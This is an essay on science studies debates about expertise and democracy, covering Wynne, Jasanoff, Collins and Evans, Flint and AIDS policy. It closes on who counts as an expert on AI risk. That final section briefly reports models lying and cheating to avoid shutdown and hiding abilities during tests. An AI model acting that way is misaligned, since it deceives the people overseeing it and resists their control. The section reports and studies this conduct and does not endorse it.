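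EFSA judges a genetically modified crop by comparing it with ordinary intensive farming. Suppose a field of modified maize supports 50 species of insect, an intensively farmed field of ordinary maize also supports 50, and one farmed with few chemicals supports 80. The modified maize does no extra harm compared with intensive farming, but a great deal compared with farming that uses few chemicals. People could therefore accept all three counts and still disagree about whether the crop is harmful.

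They also have to decide which environment they are assessing. EFSA treated the whole European Union as a single environment. But Austria has many organic farms, and pollen from a modified crop could make organic farmers lose their certification. Wynne thinks EFSA simplified for economic reasons, because a single assessment spares companies a separate one in every member state.

Regulators also have to make choices where there are gaps in the evidence. If rats show no ill effects from a chemical at a daily dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, toxicologists commonly divide that dose by 100 to allow for differences between rats and humans and among humans. That gives a limit of 1 milligram per kilogram. A more cautious assessor might divide by 1,000, and the rat experiment cannot show which is right. The US National Research Council recognised in 1983 that such choices are partly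 matters of policy. Thirty years later, Wynne told Antonsen and Nilsen that no regulator anywhere had properly put this into practice.

He also described comparisons from the 1970s and 1980s in which countries reached different decisions about the same pesticide or drug, despite having the same research. He said their committees had usually assumed different standard scenarios.

Wynne is right, then, that framing recurs inside technical work. Nobody could list all these choices in advance, because specialists discover some of them only when they find out what data they have. The choice of comparison doesn't fit well into either category in the 2016 paper, because it is too detailed for an election to settle and is not a choice about which experts to consult.

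Collins and colleagues can accept much of this, because their two phases run in parallel. A panel could send such a choice back to the politicians and continue when it had an answer. Wynne recommends something very similar. He told Antonsen and Nilsen that if he chaired an EFSA panel, he would point out where its assessment depended on a value judgement, so that the Commission had to defend that judgement in public. He also endorsed his colleague Andy Stirling's proposal that scientists give conditional answers. In the maize example, they would say that growing the crop is no worse than intensive farming but worse than farming with few chemicals.

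To do any of this, the panel has to recognise value judgements. Wynne's remedy therefore depends on the distinction he criticises Collins and Evans for drawing, although he gives good reason for drawing it repeatedly throughout the work. Specialists who share an assumption may not notice it, which is a reason to include someone who does not share it.

It is less clear what citizens would do. Brown (2015), in *Politicizing science*, observes that the debate over the problem of extension was about how far public participation should go, not what kinds of activity it might involve. This criticism also applies to Wynne. He wants citizens to negotiate what an issue means, but they might do so in a citizens' panel or a street protest, and the protesters would be much less likely to learn that EFSA had chosen a comparison. Brown also points out that something can have political effects without being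 an object of political activity. A single assessment may contain hundreds of small choices with some political effect. Citizens cannot negotiate them all, and Wynne does not offer a way to decide which ones they should.

Somebody also has to decide which objections are political. Austria and several other member states refused to grow crops that EFSA had found safe, and gave scientific reasons about their own environments. The Commission then proposed to let governments refuse, but only on non-scientific grounds. This time Wynne insisted that the dispute was about facts. He and his colleague Fern Wickson objected that conditions differ across Europe, so a crop might do more damage in one country than in another.

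If specialists decide questions of fact and citizens decide questions of value, whoever sorts objections into the two kinds has a good deal of power. In this case the Commission sorted them, and it wanted one scientific assessment to hold for the whole European Union. The EU's 2015 law lets a government ban an approved crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, but only if they do not conflict with EFSA's assessment of the environmental risk.

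## Jasanoff's reply: expertise as a form of public authority

The European Commission could sort objections to a modified crop into scientific and non-scientific ones because it had the legal power to propose the rules. Jasanoff's reply to Collins and Evans is about power of this kind. In her comment on their paper, Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, made three claims:

1. The history of science studies did not run in three waves.
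2. Institutions and political cultures decide what counts as relevant expertise.
3. Citizens take part in technical decisions to hold power to account, and they don't have to be experts to do that.

Readers can reconstruct the reasoning behind these claims from her other writings, mainly two more papers from 2003 and a chapter from 2005. The third claim is the most serious challenge to Collins and Evans because, if it is right, the limits of expertise do not determine where participation should stop.

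### Whose history?

Collins and Evans's waves describe the sociology of scientific knowledge, which grew out of studies of how scientists come to agree. Jasanoff instead studied the committees that advise American regulators. In a study published in 1990, she found that the people involved were most satisfied when a committee could discuss technical and ethical questions together and its members stayed answerable to those their advice affected. Her study examined official decisions made before scientists agreed, which Collins and Evans proposed as the subject of Wave Three twelve years later.

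Jasanoff (2012) later described a set of essays looking back on two of the field's classic books as "group identity-making". The three-wave account can be read the same way, since a scholar who accepts it also accepts that research on laboratories led the field and that a theory of expertise is the natural next step.

The objection is fair, but it only slightly weakens Collins and Evans's argument. They had said that their history was simplified, and a minister would still need to know whom to consult even if that history were wrong. The objection does explain why their paper made little use of existing work on how governments choose and control their advisers.

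### How institutions choose experts

In *Judgment Under Siege*, Jasanoff (2005) argues that governments rarely ask questions that a scientist can answer from within one discipline. They want someone to weigh mixed evidence and give a balanced opinion. She therefore thinks an expert's main qualification is judgement used in the public interest, rather than knowledge of a particular field.

Her example is the regulation of cancer-causing chemicals in the United States in the late 1970s. Laboratories give animals large doses because small ones would cause too few tumours to count, so regulators must estimate the risk to people exposed to much less. Suppose 20 of 100 rats develop tumours at a dose a thousand times the human one, and people are as sensitive as rats. If risk falls in proportion to dose, the chemical will give cancer to 2 people in 10,000, or 2,000 in a population of ten million.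 If there is a safe threshold above the human dose, the chemical will harm nobody. Even if risk is proportional, testing 10,000 rats at the human dose would be expected to produce only two tumours. The agencies assumed there was no safe threshold, because Congress had told them to prevent harm before it happened. The affected industries called such assumptions scientifically untenable and asked for review by impartial experts.

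Everyone agreed that the science should be reviewed, but not on who should review it. The question came up again in August 2003, when the White House budget office proposed to supervise outside review of the science behind major regulations. Its first draft treated funding from the regulatory agencies as a possible conflict of interest, but not funding from companies. A toxicologist paid by a chemical manufacturer would have found it easier to become a reviewer than an equally skilled one paid by an agency. About two-thirds of the 187 written responses were critical, and the office dropped the one-sided rule in April 2004.

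Jasanoff concludes that a government relies on three "bodies": a body of knowledge, the individual experts, and the official body through which they give advice. Americans tend to look for legitimacy in professional standing, the British in the individual expert's judgement and record of public service, and Germans in committees that include every relevant viewpoint. Collins and Evans later admitted that they had left out the official body.

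The budget office's draft is good evidence that institutions decide who gets to act as an expert, but not that they decide who knows toxicology. The complaint about the draft depends on this difference, since there would be nothing wrong with excluding agency-funded scientists if they had no skill to contribute.

Institutions also influence which experts exist, so Rip's objection to starting from core-sets supports Jasanoff. He wanted more attention to how earlier arrangements shape later research, though he did not think it a mistake to study how scientists reach agreement inside a field. In chemical testing, for example, regulators have long assessed one chemical at a time, although people are exposed to many at once. A thousand chemicals make 499,500 possible pairs, too many for anyone to test them all. But after decades of single-chemical testing, a minister who asks about a particular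 mixture may find that each ingredient has a core-set and that the combination has none. Collins and Evans's rule would then select experts on the ingredients rather than on the mixture.

### Taking part in order to hold power to account

Jasanoff (2003), in *(No?) Accounting for expertise*, argues that experts exercise delegated authority. Voters give power to a government, which gives some of it to advisers, and people who use power on behalf of others must explain to them how they used it. Other scientists can catch an adviser who invents data, but they have no special standing to judge whether the adviser was cautious enough on the public's behalf. Jasanoff rejects two views that governments sometimes act on. One is that all expertise is biased, so they may as well appoint advisers who share their politics. The other is that experts simply know better.

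If a committee limits how much solvent a factory may release, a woman who lives next door might ask who appointed the members, whether any of them works for the factory, and why they calculated the limit for a healthy adult when she has a baby. She is entitled to answers even if she knows no chemistry.

Collins and Evans can agree, but they reply to Jasanoff that accountability gives people rights in the political phase without making anyone competent in the technical phase. The neighbour can demand an explanation from the committee and vote against the government that appointed it, but neither right enables her to judge whether the solvent damages the liver. In a later article on populism, they compare the independence of scientific opinion with that of judges, which also limits what a majority can do without damaging democracy. The comparison supports Jasanoff as well, because judges have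 to publish their reasons and a higher court can overturn their rulings.

Jasanoff knows that people can misuse accountability. In 1998 Senator Richard Shelby added a clause to an American spending bill that opened data from publicly funded research to public inspection. He wanted the data from a Harvard study that supported strict limits on fine particles in the air. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff writes that participation of this sort "becomes an instrument to challenge scientific points on political grounds". This criticism is very close to Collins and Evans's own complaint about bringing politics openly into science. Both sides therefore need some way to tell proper challenges to experts from improper ones.

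The neighbour's question about her baby is harder for Collins and Evans. Choosing whom a limit should protect is a political decision made within the technical work, like the choice of comparison in assessing GM crops, and the committee may have hidden it in a definition such as "the maximally exposed person". It seems that the committee should have to justify that choice to her, but that she should not have a vote on what the solvent does to the liver. If so, accountability has to extend into the technical phase, giving lay people a right to reasons but no share in the scientific verdict. She may well need her own toxicologist to judge those reasons.

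### Technologies of humility

Jasanoff does not think opening committees to the public is enough. People may lack the knowledge or money to take part, or may arrive after officials have dropped the alternatives. Openness can also make disputes worse. She is more interested in what participants discuss.

Governments mostly discuss risk through predictive methods such as risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling. Jasanoff calls these "technologies of hubris", though she wants to supplement rather than abolish them. She complains that they make analysts overconfident about whatever the method leaves out, and that they exclude people who cannot express a legitimate concern in the method's terms. Analysts also tend to learn only the lessons that fit their starting assumptions. After an American-designed plant in Bhopal, India, leaked poisonous gas in 1984 and killed thousands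 of people, the chemical industry improved its internal accounting and its communication about risk, but developed no new way to assess what happens when a company moves a technology into a very different industrial culture.

Jasanoff's "technologies of humility" are habits of asking about four things: framing (what is the purpose?), vulnerability (who will be hurt?), distribution (who benefits?) and learning (how can we know?). One of her examples suits all four, though she does not work through it herself. In 1998 Delta and Pine Land, a small American cotton-seed company, patented a way to make a crop's seeds sterile, so that farmers could not save them for replanting. The method was still years from the market when rumours spread that the much larger Monsanto would buy the firm.

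An ordinary risk assessment would have asked whether the plants were safe to eat and to grow. They might have passed easily, and sterility could have counted in their favour, since sterile plants are less likely to spread. But the plants were made sterile to protect the companies' intellectual property by making farmers buy seed every year, and a safety assessment doesn't cover that purpose.

The likely harm depended on a farmer's circumstances. Farmers who already bought new seed each spring would lose nothing, while those who planted saved seed because they lacked cash could lose a season's crop. The seed companies would gain an annual sale. Farmers would gain only if the companies spent some of the extra income on breeding better varieties, and the poorest might not be able to afford them.

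Nobody had experience with the technology, so the lessons come from the campaign against it. An activist group, the Rural Advancement Foundation International, named it the "Terminator" after the film, found allies that included the Rockefeller Foundation, and forced Monsanto to back down. Jasanoff reads this as the public carrying out an assessment that official bodies had failed to provide. A plant breeder might conclude instead that a clever name had ended the product before anyone could test it. Jasanoff argues that people in different positions draw different lessons from the same events, and that a society should compare those lessons before settling on one.

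The four questions bring out what a safety assessment would miss, but they don't remove the need for specialists. Only someone who understands plant genetics can tell whether pollen from such a crop would also sterilise a neighbour's seed. The questions also don't settle who decides when the answers conflict. Poor farmers had elected neither the activists who spoke for them nor Monsanto. Jasanoff modestly calls her four points pebbles thrown into a pond, "with untested force".

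### Did science studies feed distrust of experts?

In 2016 Britain voted to leave the European Union, the United States elected Donald Trump, and Oxford Dictionaries chose "post-truth" as its word of the year. Sergio Sismondo wrote an editorial in the journal *Social Studies of Science* denying that science studies was to blame. Scholars in the field often argue that scientists could have reached a different conclusion, but Sismondo pointed out that they very rarely mean "easily". Scientists would have needed other equipment, effort, ingenuity and ways of checking results, which a politician who makes up a figure does not have.

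Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017), in *STS as science or politics?*, replied that lying on a large scale is hard work too, citing Joseph Goebbels's propaganda. If science and post-truth both take hard work, effort cannot distinguish them, and Collins and his co-authors want their colleagues to describe how the kinds of work differ. They also said that the field, by showing how politics enters science, had opened science to every sort of politics, including that of the radical right. Sismondo answered them, and Michael Lynch, an earlier critic of the third wave, also argued against them.

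Collins and colleagues claim that much of what science studies taught was "consistent with post-truth", and that scholars who treat every challenge to experts as a call for more democracy have no reply to a popular politician who challenges experts. They set aside whether the field influenced events and offer no evidence that it did. Consistency alone is a weak charge, since many true statements are consistent with what demagogues say. The lack of a reply is a more serious problem. Collins and colleagues point out that their opponents give degrees, referee papers and are appalled when tobacco companies pay scientists to fake a controversy, so these opponents already believe that there is more to expertise than reputation.

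In *No funeral bells*, Jasanoff and Simmet (2017) reply with historical examples of distrust in experts. American businesses distrusted the expert agencies of the 1930s and pressed for a 1946 law that let courts review agency decisions. From the late 1970s, industries repeatedly accused regulators of "bad science". Jasanoff and Simmet also doubt that the public has given up on experts, citing a 2016 British poll in which 85 per cent wanted politicians to consult experts on difficult decisions. This is a good reply to the claim that sociologists caused the distrust, but it does not address the complaint that sociologists had no answer to it.

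Jasanoff and Simmet argue that the facts a government uses already carry values, because somebody chose which facts mattered and how to produce them. They would therefore test any public claim by asking who made it, for whose purposes, on what authority and with what evidence. They would also ask who could criticise it, whether opposing views got a hearing, and how people settled their disagreements. A secretly funded tobacco study fails several of these tests, so Jasanoff and Simmet are not treating all claims as equal. But only someone who understands the evidence can judge whether it is any good, and a false claim might pass all the other tests.

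Jasanoff and Simmet's language sometimes obscures this. They want more "parity across competing realities", and set the findings of climate science beside the experience of people with hard working lives. A laid-off worker in Michigan has a strong claim on climate policy, which may eliminate more jobs, but the layoff is not evidence about how much sea ice there is. They accept that climate change is real, so they probably don't mean that it is. But talk of competing realities makes it harder to see that the worker and the climatologist could both be right.

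### What survives if expertise is real

Jasanoff's argument about accountability holds in full even when advisers' expertise is real, because skilled advisers and frauds alike use power on other people's behalf. Skill may even make the argument more pressing, because the public will find it harder to notice when a skilled adviser oversteps.

Jasanoff's claim that institutions decide what counts as expertise is only partly right. Institutions decide whose expertise a government will use and, through funding, which kinds exist, but appointing someone does not make them competent. Jasanoff herself seems to rely on this distinction. In 2003 she sent the White House budget office written comments opposing its plan for reviewing science, arguing that it contradicted what she and her colleagues had found in their research. She was claiming to know more about scientific advice than the officials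 did, which is what Collins and colleagues think scholars in the field should do.

Collins and Evans lack a theory of accountability and still need the one Jasanoff offers. A contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *Returning from the Brink*, responding to a later essay of Jasanoff's, observes that deciding how much evidence is enough to treat a claim as a fact for policy requires a value judgement. Expert committees routinely make that judgement, but skill in the science does not entitle them to make it unsupervised. Holst and Molander, in *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, reject the standard objections to giving experts a political role, but they still think a democracy has to design institutions that check whether its experts really are experts and whether they use their competence properly. The first check requires something like Collins and Evans's theory of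 expertise, and the second something like Jasanoff's theory of accountability.

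## Later versions of the argument and the exchange of 2025

The 2002 paper set out who should take part in the technical phase of a decision but gave politicians no rule for handling the experts' conclusion. Collins and Evans worked out such a rule over the next fifteen years. In *The politics and policy of the Third Wave*, Collins, Weinel and Evans (2010) advised governments to ask and answer as many technical questions as is reasonable, and to publicise both as widely as possible, before making "what is always a political decision". They rejected technocracy, but their main concern was technological populism, roughly the view that popular opinion can settle technical questions.

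### Overruling experts without misreporting them

Collins and Evans (2017), in *Why Democracies Need Science*, argue that a government may reject a technical consensus if it does so openly, but must not misreport what the specialists agree on or how strongly. The legal scholar David Caudill (2020), in *Expertise in Political Contexts*, quotes their condition that the consensus "must never be disguised or distorted" to make the political decision easier. Advisers, in turn, must not exaggerate their certainty to sway the decision.

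South African policy on AIDS around 2000 shows how the rule works. President Thabo Mbeki's government delayed giving the drug AZT to pregnant women with HIV. A 1994 trial in the United States and France had found that AZT cut the share of babies infected from about 25 per cent to about 8. Mbeki could have accepted this and still refused the drug, for instance to avoid depending on foreign drug companies. South Africans could then have argued about his priorities. Instead he said that scientists were still disputing whether AZT was safe.

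Weinel proposed four tests for recognising a counterfeit controversy, summarised by Caudill. The challengers' claims must belong to science, and the challengers must have relevant expertise. Specialists must still disagree among themselves, and somebody must have done scientific work that supports the challenge. A controversy that fails any of these tests is counterfeit. The controversy over AZT failed at least the test of continuing disagreement, since the drug's scientific opponents could no longer publish their views in regular journals, as Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) note in *Virtual diversity*.

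Mbeki may have believed what he said. Kowalenko argues in *Thabo Mbeki, Postmodernism, and the Consequences*, based on Mbeki's speeches and writings, that postcolonial theory led Mbeki to doubt the "Western" consensus on AIDS. A politician in that position breaks the rule without noticing, which is a good reason to have someone else describe the consensus.

An accurate description may also need more detail than politicians like to give. In September 2016 a storm brought down power lines in South Australia and the whole state lost power. Conservative politicians blamed wind power, although they had been advised that it was not the problem, according to a study by Durant that Caudill discusses. The market operator's final report found, however, that protective settings on several wind farms had contributed, because they cut the farms' output when the voltage dipped repeatedly. The politicians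 were wrong to blame the state's reliance on wind, but it would also have been wrong to say that the wind farms played no part.

### A committee to grade consensus

Collins and Evans propose a committee called the Owls, made up of social scientists and of natural scientists who understand the social analysis of science. It would tell the government what specialists agree on and how strongly, and leave the decision to politicians. Collins and Evans include social scientists because they regard the strength of a consensus as a fact about a community, and because scientists champion their own work too fiercely to judge it well. In the late 1970s, for example, Collins could have told a minister that hardly any physicists still believed Weber's claims, without judging Weber's detector himself.

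The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Common Sense Keeps Breaking Through*, thinks such a committee might be very valuable but doubts that it could cleanly separate grading a consensus from judging the science. Suppose nine of the twelve people in a core-set accept a claim, as do 950 of the 1,000 scientists in the wider field. The committee could report 75 per cent agreement or 95. Collins and Evans would presumably choose the core-set, but then the grade depends heavily on whether the three dissenters belong in it. Perhaps they do not if their experiments are incompetent, but judging that takes some knowledge of the science. The Scholars Strategy Network, an American organisation of academics, has published a proposal for a standard way to measure the range of scientific opinion. That would reduce the committee's discretion, but somebody would still have to choose whose opinions to measure.

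Shields, in *Do Democracies Need KnOWLedge?*, objects that a consensus does not guarantee truth and that a committee open to only two occupations looks elitist. The first objection does little to weaken the proposal, because the Owls would report only what specialists think. But a government would also want to know how much to rely on the agreement, and that depends partly on money. Havstad and Brown, in *What STS and Philosophy of Science Can Offer Each Other*, point out that challenging a result may require a laboratory at least as good as the one that produced it. If only one team can afford the instrument, a lack of dissent gives very little reason to trust the result. A useful grade would therefore include how many independent teams could check the result. Havstad and Brown add that good criticism sometimes leaves a field with several lasting approaches, in which case a low grade would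 not mean that the scientists had failed.

### Values that people choose

If a government may ignore a scientific consensus, it is not obvious why it should report that consensus accurately. Collins and Evans answer with elective modernism, which is "elective" because people choose the values of science without first proving them useful. They avoid the answer most people would give, that science works, because they accept the constructivist findings of Wave Two and want to defend science even where its results are poor.

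Some of these values come from the American sociologist Robert Merton. Scientists should share their findings, judge a claim regardless of who makes it, keep their own interests out of their results and subject everything to criticism. Collins and Evans add others, including honesty, clarity and a willingness to stand against the majority on the basis of an observation. They consider these values good in themselves, and think a society that shares them should prefer the views of people who try to live by them, at least about things that can be observed. *Studies of expertise and experience* (Collins and Evans, 2024) still bases the case for scientific expertise on the values of science.

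Collins and Evans ask how anyone could prefer the opinion of people who have not looked at something to that of people who have. Shalizi replies that a believer in oracles could ask the same about people who have not consulted the gods and people who have. Shalizi thinks the obvious reason to prefer observation is that it is usually far more reliable, though it sometimes goes wrong.

He is right about this part of the list. Honesty is valuable even in someone who turns out to be mistaken, but preferring people who have looked is hard to justify if looking doesn't help. Collins and Evans's own example is macroeconomic forecasting, which they thought governments should keep relying on despite its poor record. Shalizi suggests that a government could design policies that don't depend on such forecasts. A finance minister may respect forecasters' integrity and still see no reason to base a budget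 on their numbers.

### Why a core-set cannot mirror society

In *Virtual diversity*, Collins, Evans and Luis Reyes-Galindo, a sociologist and former physicist, returned to the problem of extension. They support a more diverse scientific profession as a matter of justice, but deny that it will usually improve scientific knowledge, because the groups that work on any one question are too small.

Suppose a core-set has twelve members and recruitment is perfectly fair, so its membership is like a random draw from the population. It will almost certainly include a woman, since the chance of drawing twelve men is 1 in 4,096. About 69 per cent of the time, it will include nobody from a minority that makes up 3 per cent of the population. If one person in a thousand is a hill farmer, the core-set will include one only about 1.2 per cent of the time.

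This explains why Collins and colleagues make an exception for some research where women's experience is relevant. Early primatologists, who were men, concentrated on aggression in species where males dominate. As women entered the field, they studied other species and paid more attention to females, and primatologists discovered a much wider range of social structures. But in most fields the missing knowledge belongs to a small group, and making the profession fairer would rarely bring a member of that group into the right core-set.

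The arithmetic is sound, and Collins and colleagues later complained that none of their critics mentioned it. But it applies only to people who join a panel by chance, and a ministry that wants a sheep farmer on its panel can invite one. Collins and colleagues answer that a farmer without scientific training could not converse with the scientists. They regard the AIDS activists who learned to do so as a rare exception. Yet they also hold that only one side has to learn the other's language, so scientists who can talk to farmers could have one on the panel to correct them.

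They propose instead that scientists acquire interactional expertise in what outside groups know and bring it into the science themselves. They call this virtual diversity and want it to become a norm of science. Researchers did something similar in Siribinha, a fishing village in north-eastern Brazil, where they spent long periods with the fishers and compared local knowledge with scientific classifications. They learned that the official closed season did not match when fish spawned there. Changing the closed season helped both the fishers and conservation, without any fisher having to become a scientist.

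Collins and colleagues warn against "virtual diversity lite", in which a scientist has a few superficial conversations and then claims to speak for a group. But they also say the scientists in Cumbria might have needed only quite shallow knowledge of sheep. Anyone could have understood the farmers' warning about fences in a minute. The farmers lacked a way to make the scientists act on it, and virtual diversity would not have given them one.

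### Flint and the four replies

*Social Studies of Science* published the article in 2025 with four critical comments and a reply. Shobita Parthasarathy, a science-policy scholar at the University of Michigan, based her comment partly on the city of Flint. In April 2014, Flint stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began using water from the Flint River. Nobody treated the river water to prevent corrosion, so lead from the pipes got into it. When residents complained, officials told them the water was safe. Marc Edwards, an expert on lead in water at Virginia Tech, concluded that it was not, and in October 2015 the city returned to Detroit's supply.

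Parthasarathy calls Edwards exactly the kind of translator that virtual diversity requires. But she argues that his focus on lead kept him from appreciating other problems, such as Legionnaires' disease, a pneumonia caused by waterborne bacteria. She concludes that scientists should involve communities throughout an investigation instead of translating for them. In a 2026 column, which the Ford School's *Shobita Parthasarathy on how to repair trust in science* (2026) summarises, she points to India's official support for "grassroots innovations" by people without credentials.

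Collins and colleagues reply that Edwards resolved one of the residents' complaints, and that a more complete practitioner of virtual diversity would have dealt with all of them. This makes the proposal hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on too little virtual diversity. If Edwards fell short, few scientists will do better, because he was unusually well prepared. According to *Association between a graduate-level ethics course and engineering students' priorities, ethical awareness*, he had helped create a course in 2010 in response to the gap between engineers and the public.

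Legionnaires' disease is not the best example for Parthasarathy either, since Edwards and his colleagues published research on the bacteria in Flint's water in 2016. Her stronger evidence is the residents' own work, and an account in which one scientist translated for the city leaves most of it out. Residents organised and collected the water samples that Edwards's team tested, and *Flint community science leadership* describes their continuing leadership as a less familiar part of the story.

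Parthasarathy also objected that virtual diversity would erase the emotion and urgency that affected people bring. In response Collins and colleagues set out what they think makes science a distinct institution, in a table with this content:

| Part of the institution | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Shared aspiration | Groups of experts seek truths about the observable world that hold everywhere |
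| Individual duty | Scientists report their findings honestly, accurately and clearly |
| Procedures | Careful observation, blind tests, replication and claims that evidence could refute; small expert groups with controlled entry; criticism by expert peers; arguments meant to convince experts and not citizens |

They regard the aspiration and the duty as necessary but not sufficient. An honest researcher can still see what they hope to see, so science also needs procedures that weaken people's commitment to a hypothesis.

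This is a good answer about results, since the amount of lead in a sample does not depend on the anger of the person who collected it. But anger was a large part of why anyone tested the water, and the table does not cover how scientists choose what to investigate. Parthasarathy can accept every procedure in the table and still want residents to help make that choice.

In *Can democracy save children's lives?*, Brice Laurent rejects the "dualist" separation of knowledge from politics. He treats expertise as a constitutional problem, in which a society must ensure that both its scientific and its political representations are robust. Collins and colleagues answer that science and politics may be as hard to separate as the oil and water in an emulsion, but are still different things. This answers the claim that science and politics do not differ, but it does not address Laurent's concern with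 legitimacy, since farmers would not have chosen the scientist who spoke for them.

South Africa, one of Laurent's examples, supports him in another way. In *Experts and the Will of the People*, Collins, Evans and colleagues describe scientific expertise as one of the checks and balances of a democracy. Mbeki's government changed course after campaigns by scientists, journalists and civil society groups, and in 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered it to make nevirapine, a similar drug, more widely available. The Owls could have called the controversy counterfeit, but they would have had no power to order anyone to supply a drug.

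The other two critics wrote about distrust. Banu Subramaniam, a feminist scholar who trained as a biologist, argued that science's historical part in colonial oppression would alienate the public. The sociologist Charles Thorpe cited the Cumbrian farmers' long resentment of the authorities. Collins and colleagues praise Thorpe's grasp of their work and regret the overbearing behaviour that caused such distrust. They think patient engagement by scientists could help. But by their own account, outsiders can acquire interactional expertise only if the group lets them join its social life. Farmers who think a ministry has deceived them about Sellafield may not want to socialise with its scientists, and without that contact virtual diversity cannot begin.

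### *Veritocracy*

During the exchange, Collins and Evans announced a longer statement of their position, which they published as *Veritocracy* (Collins and Evans 2026). They argue that the erosion of truth is pushing Western democracies towards populism. They want citizens to learn at school how science really works, and politicians to adopt an explicit culture of truth. A "veritocracy" is a democracy with truth at its heart. They also offer criteria for telling real sciences from fields that do not deserve the name.

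One of the fields Collins and Evans exclude is economics as now practised. They say that economists work in a circle within their own models and do not care how these map onto reality. Nine years earlier they had defended governments' reliance on macroeconomic forecasts. The new position fits better with elective modernism, which justifies listening to experts on the grounds that they seek the truth about the world. But many economists spend their careers measuring the effects of real policies and would say that they do seek this truth. The exclusion also leaves open whom a finance minister should consult instead.

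### When the strength of the consensus is in dispute

The rule against misreporting is easiest to apply when almost all specialists agree, as they did about AZT. Flint is a harder case. Heterodox Academy's *The Well-Intended Perversion of Science Following the Flint Water Crisis* (2025) reports a conference session at which Edwards, Siddhartha Roy and Hernan Gomez challenged the widespread belief that lead had permanently disabled many of the city's children. Special-education enrolment had risen sharply after the crisis, but the three researchers found that the average blood lead level of Flint's children was never higher than that of children in the rest of Michigan.

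A state official might have to decide whether to keep paying for extra special-education classes in Flint. The official may pay for them whatever the scientific findings, because the children need teaching whether or not lead caused their difficulties. The rule matters when the official explains the decision.

Some of the science is not in serious dispute. Lead harms children's brains, and nobody has found a safe level. A 2016 study led by the paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha found that the share of young children in Flint with high blood lead rose from 2.4 to 4.9 per cent after the city changed its water source. An official who denied that lead is dangerous would be misreporting a strong consensus.

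Whether the lead caused the rise in special education is a separate question. A few children can be harmed without the average changing much. Hanna-Attisha's figures imply 25 more children with high blood lead in every thousand, and if each child's level rose by 5 micrograms per decilitre, the average would rise by only about 0.1. But 25 children in a thousand could not account for a large rise in enrolment unless lower levels of lead also did lasting damage. The challenge seems to pass all four of Weinel's tests, because it is a scientific claim, the people making it have relevant expertise, they have data, and specialists disagree about it. The official should therefore not say either that scientists agree the water disabled a generation or that they have shown it did not.

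The Owls could confirm that the dispute is genuine but would find it hard to grade. They would have to decide whether the average matters more than the most exposed children, which is a question for the lead-poisoning specialists who are in dispute. They could still report separately on the danger of lead, the rise in exposure and the cause of the children's difficulties, and say where specialists disagree about how much agreement there is. The official could then give an accurate but complex account.

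## Who the experts on AI risk are

Before the Owls could grade the consensus on AI risk, somebody would have to tell them whose opinions to count. Collins and Evans would look for the core-set, but each question has its own, and AI risk is not one question. Suppose a company is about to release a model that might help people make a dangerous virus. At least six groups could claim to be the experts on whether it should, and each has studied a different part of the problem:

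| Group | What their work bears on | Where they speak as citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers in general | How training changes what a model can do | Whether such models are worth having |
| Researchers on misalignment and dangerous capabilities | Whether the model will give the help, and whether it hides abilities during tests | How much remaining danger is acceptable |
| Biologists and security specialists | Which laboratory steps would still stop a novice, and how an attacker would get round the safeguards | How much open research to give up for safety |
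| Social scientists | How companies and laboratories behave under competitive pressure | Whose interests should give way |
| Forecasters | How likely an attack is within a stated period | Whether that likelihood is too high |
| Company leaders | What the company will spend on safeguards, and what its rivals' releases would make it do | Whether the company may impose the risk on others |

The first group is the largest, and is often what people mean by "AI experts". But someone who designs faster training methods may never have tested a model for dangerous behaviour. On AI risk, they are like a physicist from another specialty assessing gravitational-wave research, though they could still notice a badly run experiment.

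Researchers on misalignment are the nearest thing to a core-set on whether models pursue goals nobody intended. They experiment on the same models that other machine-learning researchers build. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites cases of models lying and cheating to avoid being shut down. Other researchers can repeat the experiments, even if they dispute what such behaviour means. A sceptic could object that misalignment researchers entered the field because they were already worried, and that Collins counts even astrologers as experts in astrology, but astronomers cannot check a horoscope by repeating an experiment.

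The test suits forecasters and company leaders poorly. Forecasters weigh other people's evidence and seldom produce their own, so any case for listening to them depends on how accurate their past forecasts were. When chief executives predict that companies will race one another, they are partly describing their own plans.

### Does concern follow knowledge?

If misalignment is a separate speciality, we would expect most machine-learning researchers to know little about its literature. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched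 on.

Respondents who knew the literature were more worried. Field also asked how well they knew the term "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. This explains experts' scepticism the way the deficit model explains the public's, by a lack of knowledge, and Field's own data give it limited support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The correlation may also arise because people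 who worry about AI risk read more about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme through which Field did the survey, and only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied.

Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and their opinions hardly changed. If ignorance were the main obstacle, a clear explanation by a leading researcher might have changed them a little, although one passage conveys far less than a whole literature. Most respondents did not know the specialists' vocabulary, but 77 per cent already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

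The survey is better evidence that the two groups differ than that either is right. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could accuse them of ignorance too. The difference between the groups matters when somebody reports what "AI researchers" think. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers in a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2, so a minority must have given much higher figures. A minister who heard only the median would not know whether that minority included the people who had studied the risk.

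### What 272 specialists agreed on

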